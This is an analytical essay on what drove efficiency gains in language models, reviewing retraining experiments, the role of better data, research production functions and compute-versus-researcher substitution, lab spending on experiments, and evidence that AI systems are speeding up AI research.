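There is reason to think that data contributed a lot to the gains in language models. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the gain between them would be about a million-fold, and Ho doesn't think their designs differ by nearly enough to explain that. He suggests that most of the gain came from better data, or that some improvements are worth more at larger scale. He thinks both matter, but he isn't sure that either accounts for the full gain. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and often machine-written text aimed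 at the tasks they care about, and they now spend billions of dollars on it.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates how much different improvements contributed to the fall in training costs. Its example is nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat costs about $73, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 or so that GPT-2 cost in 2019. The essay's guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, better-tuned software 2.5 and better data 8. A large factor for data is plausible, because GPT-2 learned from pages that people had linked to on Reddit, while nanochat learned from a carefully selected collection of educational text. But the author admits to having no experience of training language models, and the four factors are only guesses that multiply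 to the right total. Swapping the 5 and the 8 would fit just as well. Deciding between them would require training the same network on both collections of text.

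## Experiments that retrain old and new methods side by side

The models behind the statistical estimates came from many laboratories, which used different data, settings and budgets. In a retraining experiment, one team trains both the old design and the new one under the same conditions, so it knows what changed between them. Because this is expensive, most teams that have tried it trained only small models and had to extrapolate to large ones.

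### A 1989 digit reader with later methods

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and his colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on the original workstation and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from MNIST to the same size, and he guessed at design details that the 1989 paper leaves out. His copy misread 4.09% of 2,007 test images, compared with 5.00% for the original. He then added methods from the following three decades one by one.

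| Network | Training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| Adding the error measure now usual for classification | 7,291 | 4.38% |
| Adding AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| Adding copies of the images shifted by up to a pixel | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| Adding dropout and rectified units | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| 1989 methods with more data | 50,000 | 2.74% |
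| All the later methods with more data | 50,000 | 1.25% |

The later methods removed about 60% of the errors without any new images. The new error measure made the result slightly worse at first, because the network memorised its training images perfectly. Most of the improvement came from shifting the training images and using dropout, which both discourage memorising. But the final version went through the images 80 times instead of 23, which would have taken more than ten days on the 1989 workstation.

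The gains from extra data and better methods partly overlapped. Training on seven times as many images cut the test error by 1.35 percentage points with the 1989 methods, but by only 0.34 points with the later ones. The smaller reduction amounts to about seven test images, so it could be due to chance.

Karpathy made little further progress with a network of this size. Some later inventions, such as residual connections, which let a signal skip layers, mainly help to keep much larger networks stable. A miniature Transformer for images performed worse than the old convolutional design. He concluded that further gains would need a larger network, and so more computing power.

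A lack of computing power would also have slowed the search for better methods. A hundred trial runs take two and a half hours on Karpathy's laptop and would have taken 300 days on the 1989 workstation. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Karpathy argues that computing infrastructure and software limited progress for decades, and he gives much of the credit for AlexNet to the engineers who built faster chips, bigger hard drives and CUDA. This is a lot to conclude from one tiny network, especially as his experiment found a large gain from methods that the workstation could have run. But slow trial runs help to explain why researchers took so long to find those methods.

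### Why small gains do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for language models. They replaced one component at a time in a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Models at that loss are very weak, typically giving the right token a probability of about 0.5%.

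| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each attention or feed-forward step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Marking word positions by rotation instead of by adding numbers | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU for GeLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler way of rescaling signals | 1.09 |
| A different schedule for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05 |

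No single change doubled efficiency, and the changes together achieved less than their separate gains suggest. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by building a "retro" Transformer with four components reverted to roughly their 2017 state. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer should need 3.55 times less compute than the retro one, but it needed only 1.33 times less. Compared with an LSTM, the modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, while the prediction was 21.7 times less.

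They note that a modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than a Model T did, because the parts don't suit each other. Similarly, removing one part from a finished design can exaggerate how much that part contributed when people first added it. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers is likely to overestimate the total in the same way.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many runs, while individual training curves give 2.7 and 5.9. The combined gain is smaller than the product either way, but the later improvements to the Transformer could have multiplied efficiency by anywhere from 1.33 to 2.7.

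### Why the Transformer's advantage grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained each design at many sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 29 million, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. After subtracting an irreducible error of 1.9, they found that the remaining loss of every design fell as a power law in compute, with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer, and to reach 4.4 it needed 29 times as much.

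A little algebra explains why the gap widens. Suppose that a Transformer trained with C FLOP has a reducible error of a × C^(−0.093), and an LSTM has b × C^(−0.067). Let G be the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain, so that the LSTM needs G × C to reach the same error:

b × (G × C)^(−0.067) = a × C^(−0.093)

Solving for G gives

G = (b/a)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1)

The first factor is a constant. The second is C raised to the power of about 0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. If the two exponents were equal, this power would be zero and the advantage would be the same at every scale.

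Most improvements seem to give constant gains. The two Transformers have nearly equal exponents, and so do Transformers trained with and without AdamW. This agrees with the early experiments at Baidu, which did not include the Transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to an assumed 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and calculated a total gain of about 3,360 over the LSTM.

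| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with a Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Balancing model size and text as Hoffmann advised instead of Kaplan | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% |

The gains in the first two rows depend on scale and together make up 88% of the total. The last row includes a twofold gain, taken from other researchers' work, for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few to process each token. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate.

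Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain of 3.7 rather than measuring it in a training experiment. They assumed that Hoffmann's formula is correct and that developers followed Kaplan's advice until they learned better. They acknowledge that nobody knows what balance many developers used.

Extrapolation is a bigger weakness. The largest models in the experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the calculation for 2023 extends the curves about 100,000-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues kept the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho adds that the dependence on scale may itself change with scale, so even a perfect fit to small models could give wrong estimates for large ones.

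The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very few have done the same for LSTMs. Better settings for large LSTMs could narrow the gap. Similarly, researchers long thought that plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until recent work nearly closed that gap with carefully chosen settings.

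Results from 2017 provide a partial check. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, used the original Transformer paper's translation scores to estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain in compute efficiency. In one comparison, a rival system trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP did no better than a Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸. Gundlach and colleagues' curves give a 77-fold gain for budgets of that period. The rival translation systems weren't plain LSTMs, so the estimates should differ somewhat. The comparison supports a large advantage for the Transformer by 2017 but doesn't cover the later thousandfold growth in budgets.

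### The baseline sets the rate of progress

If gains depend on scale, a yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on which old method researchers compare with. Suppose a company invents nothing new and trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using 4.1 times more compute than the year before. Compared with an LSTM, the model's compute-equivalent gain rises by about 63% a year, because each larger budget widens the Transformer's lead. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the gain stays at 2, so the rate is zero.

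Because the advantage of a new method can depend on scale, it is also hard to divide the credit between methods and compute. By the fitted curves, a well-balanced 2017-type Transformer has an advantage over the LSTM of about 14 times at 10¹⁶ FLOP and about 1,300 times at 2023 budgets. The whole gain required both the invention of the Transformer and the money for larger training runs.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much efficiency would have improved if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, it finds that the total gain by 2025 would have been about 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of that smaller gain comes from the switch to the Transformer.

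The estimates may even understate how much the gains depend on scale, because Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models have a constant advantage of a factor of 2. Forethought points to two studies in which that advantage grew with compute, reaching a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP in one and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. These results differ too widely to give a reliable figure, but both contradict the assumption of a constant advantage.

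### Methods that harm small models

To find out whether restricting access to advanced chips would stop AI progress, Sanderson and colleagues sorted improvements by whether they need large amounts of compute. They then added several of these improvements, one at a time, to a small, plain language model and counted how many training steps each version took to match the plain model's final loss. They report the results as ratios, and a ratio below 1 means that the change made training less efficient.

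| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each word is compared with only some earlier words) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (parts of the attention step share stored numbers) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation (rescaling signals within the network) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position codes | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

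Sanderson and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that sparse and multi-query attention need scale, while layer normalisation and rotary codes help at any size. Sparse and multi-query attention stopped doing harm in the larger model, but neither beat the plain design. Layer normalisation and rotary codes lost much of their advantage when the model roughly doubled in size. Each run also lasted 50,000 steps, compared with about 600,000 for full training, so a method that mainly speeds up early learning would look better than it is.

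The combined gain in this experiment is close to the product of the separate gains. In the smaller model, the product is 3.65 and the measured gain was 3.48. Whether improvements overlap probably depends on which ones people combine. Gundlach and colleagues' combinations included four or more changes and, in one case, a switch to a different type of network.

The evidence that the largest advances need scale comes mostly from published results, and some of the comparisons are weak. For example, one estimate for mixture-of-experts models, an 11-fold gain, comes from comparing the GPU-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that the two models also differ in data, chips and much else.

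FlashAttention performs the same calculation as standard attention but reorganises how a GPU moves data in and out of memory. In the larger model it cut training time from 484 minutes to 320, but its compute-equivalent gain was exactly 1. Estimates based on FLOP therefore miss the time saved, which would matter to a developer who pays for chips by the hour.

### Old and new recipes crossed with old and new data

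Neither team tested whether better training text could explain progress. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued from experience that it explains a large part, because few recent changes to the learning method had made a massive difference. He considered the move to reinforcement learning the main exception, but noted that it also depended on good data.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published recipe for training a language model and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published their methods in full. The collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a trained program. Patel and Han combined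 recipes and collections from different years and trained the resulting models with between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Patel and Han compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because loss is a poor comparison between models trained on different text. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 to 2025 data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe gave a gain of 3.7. On a log scale, better data accounted for about two-thirds of the combined improvement.

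*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also guesses that better data mattered more than better learning methods for nanochat, though this concerns different models and benchmarks.

The gains of 12.0 and 3.7 multiply to about 44, but Patel and Han estimate that changing the recipe and the data together gives a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. They describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each recipe and each data set explains 88% of the variation in scores. However, effects that add up in benchmark scores multiply in compute only if every tenfold increase in compute raises the score by the same amount. The joint figure is the better measure of total progress, since a developer in 2025 would use both the new recipe and the new data.

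That rate is also slow compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8 a year, perhaps partly because Patel and Han started in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer. Starting there leaves out the switch to the Transformer, so the finding that data mattered most after GPT-2 is compatible with the switch being the largest gain since the LSTM in 2012.

The two teams also measured different things. Alex Fogelson, a co-author of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, says their gains are in loss, not performance on practical tasks. He also says they do not claim that better data must account for the rest of the 22,000-fold gain. Carefully chosen educational text could greatly improve a model's answers to exam questions while barely changing how well it predicts ordinary web pages.

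Patel and Han's choice of benchmarks may have favoured better data. The program that filtered Ultra-FineWeb was trained to select text that improves a model's performance. If its makers measured performance with question-answering tests like those in the experiment, part of the gain of 12.0 reflects how well the text suits the tests. The gain on those tests would still be real, but less of it might carry over to writing or programming.

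Data quality may also matter less in large models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has so little capacity that developers must choose its training text carefully, while a large one can learn from text of mixed quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a huge amount of compute would have to train on the same pages dozens of times. Forethought cites experiments in which filtering helped when compute was limited, but training on all the text worked best with enough compute.

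Some evidence from larger training runs points the other way. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of data sets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which the new collection cut the compute needed tenfold, although most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another. Data can therefore bring large gains beyond the smallest models, but nobody has published the same test at the roughly 10²⁶ FLOP that frontier models now use.

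Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on network design mattered little. They think its main contribution was to make large training runs possible. As models grow, training signals can explode or vanish, and chips can run out of memory or sit idle waiting for data. Solving these problems may bring little or no gain in a small model, which could have trained without the solution. If they are right, small-scale retraining experiments systematically underestimate the benefits of this work.

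### Ordinary improvements, post-training and the models of 2026

The experiments give fairly similar estimates of the gain from ordinary improvements to the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply a 1.3- to 2.7-fold gain from the changes they combined, Sanderson and colleagues found a 1.8- to 3.5-fold gain from three changes, and Patel and Han found a 3.7-fold gain from six years of published recipes. Even the highest estimate works out at about 24% a year, slower than the recent 49% a year improvement in computing performance per dollar. At a fixed small scale, cheaper chips have probably contributed more than better network designs since the Transformer appeared.

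None of these experiments covered post-training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) notes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its pre-training loss. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as using roughly 10 times more training compute would have, which is larger than any of the measured gains from changes to the Transformer. The estimate counts only training compute, and reasoning models also cost more to run.

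Forethought expects the gains from reinforcement learning to grow with scale, because developers can only reward successes and small models rarely succeed. It also says a clean test would be difficult, because any earlier stage of training could change the result and researchers have no agreed way to measure how well the new skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

Pre-training may have changed since these experiments. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investment in research and compute, and a smaller part to AI systems helping with research. Experiments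 on public recipes up to 2025 can't separate these causes, because the methods and data behind OpenAI's newest models are not public.

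## Models of what researchers and experiments contribute

Retraining experiments show how much better the new methods are, but not why they appeared when they did. Researchers found these methods mostly by running trials on computers, so the pace of discovery should depend on the number of researchers and how much compute they had for trials. Economists describe this dependence with a research production function, which predicts the rate of discovery from the effort put into research.

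### A formula for discovery

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this version for AI companies:

yearly gain in methods = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of existing methods, measured by how much each operation of compute achieves. K is the compute used for research, L is the amount of research labour, and F combines the two into a single measure of research effort. θ is a constant.

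The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is 1, a fixed effort improves methods by the same percentage every year. If φ is 0.5, then once methods are four times as good, the same effort yields only half the percentage gain, because new ideas are harder to find. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the effort only doubles the gain.

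The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists calculated that keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because the industry kept adding researchers. Research productivity in AI could also be falling despite fast progress, since the number of researchers and their computing budgets have both grown quickly.

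### What a doubling of effort buys

The two exponents combine into r = λ/(1 − φ), the long-run return to research. Doubling total effort multiplies the efficiency of methods by 2^r. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, so doubling effort would make methods 2.3 to 3.7 times as efficient. Their estimate for OpenAI is lower, at about 0.95, which gives a factor of 1.9. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives this estimate, along with one that researchers have about twice the weight of experimental compute in OpenAI's research.

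Even with the smaller weight, compute may have contributed more to the growth because it grew faster. OpenAI's staff grew about 1.6-fold a year. If its experimental compute grew fivefold a year, as frontier training compute did, then under the formula methods would improve about 2.2-fold a year, with compute accounting for 63% of that gain on a log scale. The fivefold figure is an assumption, and the estimate of r is uncertain. But the calculation suggests that compute also drove some of the progress usually credited to better methods, through experiments rather than the final training run.

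Much of the interest in r is about what would happen if AI systems did all the research. Methods that are twice as efficient would let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If r is above 1, the doubled effort would more than double efficiency again, and progress would keep speeding up without any new hardware. Whitfill and Wu call this a "software intelligence explosion" in their title.

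Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and two corrections would move them in opposite directions. Epoch AI points out that the usual estimates assume methods improve threefold a year. At Ho's newer guess of tenfold, r would roughly double, because tenfold growth is 2.1 times as fast as threefold growth on a log scale. However, some improvements only help in larger training runs, as the Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM showed. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that methods might improve half as fast if training compute stayed fixed, which would halve r. The two corrections would nearly cancel, but both are rough guesses, so the true value of r could be above or below 1.

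### Can more researchers replace experiments?

The formula's predictions depend heavily on how F combines people and compute. Good researchers might save compute by designing better trials and learning more from small ones. Or a company might have more ideas than it has chips to test, so hiring would achieve little. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. When σ is above 1, either input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is 0, the company needs both in fixed proportions, so extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

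Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, and the companies bought far more compute per employee, as would be expected if they could easily replace people with compute. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which means halving the relative price of compute would raise compute per researcher about sixfold.

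They then changed one assumption and counted research compute in units of a frontier training run, because a trial large enough to be informative in 2016 may be far too small in 2024. A fixed number of operations covers fewer such experiments each year. Frontier runs grew faster than chip prices fell, so the cost of a frontier-sized experiment rose, and it rose faster than wages. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although negative values have no meaning in the model. Data from the same companies and years therefore imply that compute easily replaces researchers under the first measure and can't replace them at all under the second.

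| Version of the estimate | σ, counting compute in operations | σ, counting frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different way of pricing compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar across these checks, which is fair for the right-hand column. But the left-hand estimate falls below 1 when they price compute differently, which would make researchers and compute complements rather than substitutes.

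The right-hand column has a more serious weakness. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute. The number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run is therefore constant in their data, which can hardly show how companies respond when that number changes. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The column's assumption that experiments need to be frontier-sized is still reasonable. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Reinforcement learning for reasoning would probably also have seemed a waste of time on a model the size of GPT-2.

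### What past inventions cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute for every experiment in the papers that introduced them.

The original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine. A 2024 paper on training models to predict several tokens at once used 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the final training run of GPT-3. Excluding the innovations that used the least compute, compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. This was faster than chips became cheaper, but half as fast, on a log scale, as the compute used in frontier training runs grew.

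Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation. Most of these were ways of splitting a model across many chips. Their inventors could check them with a few training steps because the calculation didn't change, but they still needed many chips. One 2021 method for combining several ways of splitting the work used hardware with a peak speed about 5,600 times that of the machine used for the Transformer, so a university group with a small cluster could not have tested it.

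Barnett calculates that about half of the innovations would have been possible even if researchers had been limited to at most the compute used to train GPT-2, or to at most eight H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. He concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow progress in methods dramatically. This supports the view that clever researchers can achieve a lot with little compute, at least when first demonstrating an idea.

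The figures exclude failed attempts, though, and most of the later work of showing that a method still helps in a much larger model. If nine ideas fail for each one that succeeds, and each failure takes as much compute to test, the true total is ten times the published figure. Barnett also had no access to the unpublished methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and he left out post-training. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, so an invention may have needed less compute than it used.

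### Where laboratories spend their compute

Company accounts include spending on failed experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on R&D compute with the estimated cost of the training runs that produced their released models.

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
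|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. OpenAI's total comes from press reports of documents shown to investors, and Epoch AI had to guess how the company spread its research costs over several years. The cost of the final runs is uncertain too. For GPT-4.5, the largest, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU per hour. At the top of each range, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of OpenAI's total.

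Most of the money therefore went to things other than the final runs. Much of it went to experiments, but some went to making synthetic training data and training models that the companies never released. This share of spending overstates the share of computing operations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

Companies would hardly spend this way if experiments mattered little. The figures also mean that records of training compute since 2012 leave out most of the compute used for recent models, because they cover only final runs. A company that follows the leaders should be able to skip some trials. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not.

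### Does the length of tasks follow compute?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker model how growth in compute affects METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI models can complete. They assume that compute is the only scarce input to research, that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that methods improve as experimental compute grows. Both the horizon and OpenAI's compute had grown at steady rates since 2018 or 2019. Under these assumptions, the horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the horizon.

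They tested one part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share methods. On a log scale, a single slope relating compute to the horizon explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which growth slows towards 2030, and found that a one-month horizon would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

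Adding researchers to the model changes little. With the OpenAI estimates above, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The steady trends can't confirm the theory, since any cause that grew smoothly over those years would fit them equally well.

The theory fits 2026 badly. METR's time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months instead of every seven. If its growth rate were still proportional to that of compute, compute growth would have had to rise from fivefold to about 23-fold a year, and frontier training runs have not grown nearly that fast. Some of the mismatch may come from METR's new set of tasks. But Whitfill and colleagues warned that their model would stop working if AI systems began to supply enough research labour to speed up progress by themselves.

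### AI systems as researchers

Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI contributed nothing to research before 2025, which is reasonable for most of the period since 2012 but would be wrong for 2026. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and people supervised it. The figure shows how the division of work changed, but not how much sooner the work was finished, since Claude may have led tasks that would have taken a person little time.

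Another measure is the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to this number and found that each implied coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. In a simple version, where coding and other work have equal weight in research, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful for code written by AI. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

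The strongest evidence on speed comes from METR's independent assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's researchers had access to internal data from mid-August to late October, including scores for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main finding, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but called that number very uncertain. It was more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as a cause, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

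In informal polls, employees using the best internal model gave a much higher estimate, putting their own productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI. METR gave these answers little weight because employees put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. The gap between 12 and two would appear if experiments limit progress however quickly people write code, but it would also appear if employees overestimated their gains.

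Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most useful, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts as a way to avoid helping others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as agreeing that AI was speeding up research, though "it’s hard to say exactly how much". METR noted that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

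METR's time horizons rise whenever models improve, whatever the cause, so they don't measure research speed. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, though this hasn't been tested. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the true horizon has grown faster than the published one.

Progress on real work seems to lag behind. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of task its models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The data cover only five months at one company, but METR's own tests of judgement also suggest a lag. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems,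 a routine part of its own staff's research, and that the staff found none of them useful.

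## Counts of who did the research

Any formula for discovery needs a measure of research effort, but few companies publish their head counts. Papers are easier to count because nearly all of them list a date and their authors' employers. By these counts, AI research grew quickly after 2012, and the most expensive part of it moved from universities to companies. It is much harder to tell from the counts whether that move sped up progress.

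### How fast the field grew

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 102,000 AI publications in computer science in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, growth of about 9% a year. Submissions to the leading conferences grew faster. NeurIPS received 9,467 in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), growth of about 18% a year. CVPR, the main computer vision conference, received 16,092 in 2026, up 24% from the year before, and accepted about a quarter of them, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026). About 26,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2025. The conference published 90 papers in 1987, its first year, according to Paper Copilot's *NIPS statistics*.

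Submission and publication counts don't show how many researchers there were, because one researcher may submit several papers a year, and a rejected paper often goes to the next conference and is counted again. Still, if publications are even a rough guide to effort, the field as a whole grew too slowly to explain the gains in methods. Even at the highest estimate of the return to research, r = 1.9, a 2.5-fold rise in effort would make methods only about six times as efficient. Estimates of the efficiency gain for language models over a similar period range from about a hundredfold to more than ten thousandfold. Growth in experimental compute, or a shift of researchers towards the most productive topics, must have mattered more than growth in the number of papers.

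### The 2012 contest as a natural experiment

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, asked which organisations gained places at leading conferences because of deep learning. They treated AlexNet's win as a largely unexpected shock and collected 171,394 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at 57 leading computer science conferences. Ten of the conferences, including NeurIPS and CVPR, cover AI. The other 47 cover subjects such as mobile computing and software engineering, which deep learning had affected much less.

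Ahmed and Wahed could not confirm that the two groups of conferences were moving in parallel before 2012, so they could not simply subtract the change at the 47 from the change at the ten. They instead used generalised synthetic control, which finds patterns over time that the 47 conferences share and uses the years before 2012 to estimate how strongly each AI conference followed each pattern. It then projects each AI conference forward as if it had kept following those patterns as strongly as before. For example, suppose companies' papers at the other conferences rose by 5 a year after 2012, and one AI conference had always followed that pattern twice as strongly. The method predicts a rise of 10 papers a year there. If the real rise was 30, it attributes the extra 20 to the shock.

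The table gives the average effect in papers per AI conference per year. The large technology companies are the 46 on the Fortune Global 500, a list of the world's biggest companies by revenue. The university ranks come from the QS World University Rankings.

| Group | Every paper counted in full | Papers divided among their authors |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | +46.6 | +26.0 |
| Large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
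| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (could be chance) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (could be chance) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

The right-hand column is the better guide to who did the work, because the left-hand column counts a paper by a Google researcher and a Stanford researcher once for companies and again for elite universities. Many of the new papers were joint papers like this. Papers by companies alone rose by only 8 per conference, while joint papers with universities rose by 41. About 26 of the joint papers involved a university in the top 50, and about 4 involved one ranked between 301 and 500. Papers from large companies outside technology did not increase.

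Ahmed and Wahed ran sensible checks on their method. They found no effect over the next three years when they pretended that the shock had come in 2009, and none at software engineering conferences when they treated those as the affected group. Using the 2011 university rankings, which the shock could not have influenced, gave similar results. Using the US News ranking halved the gain for the top 50 universities to 19 papers, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

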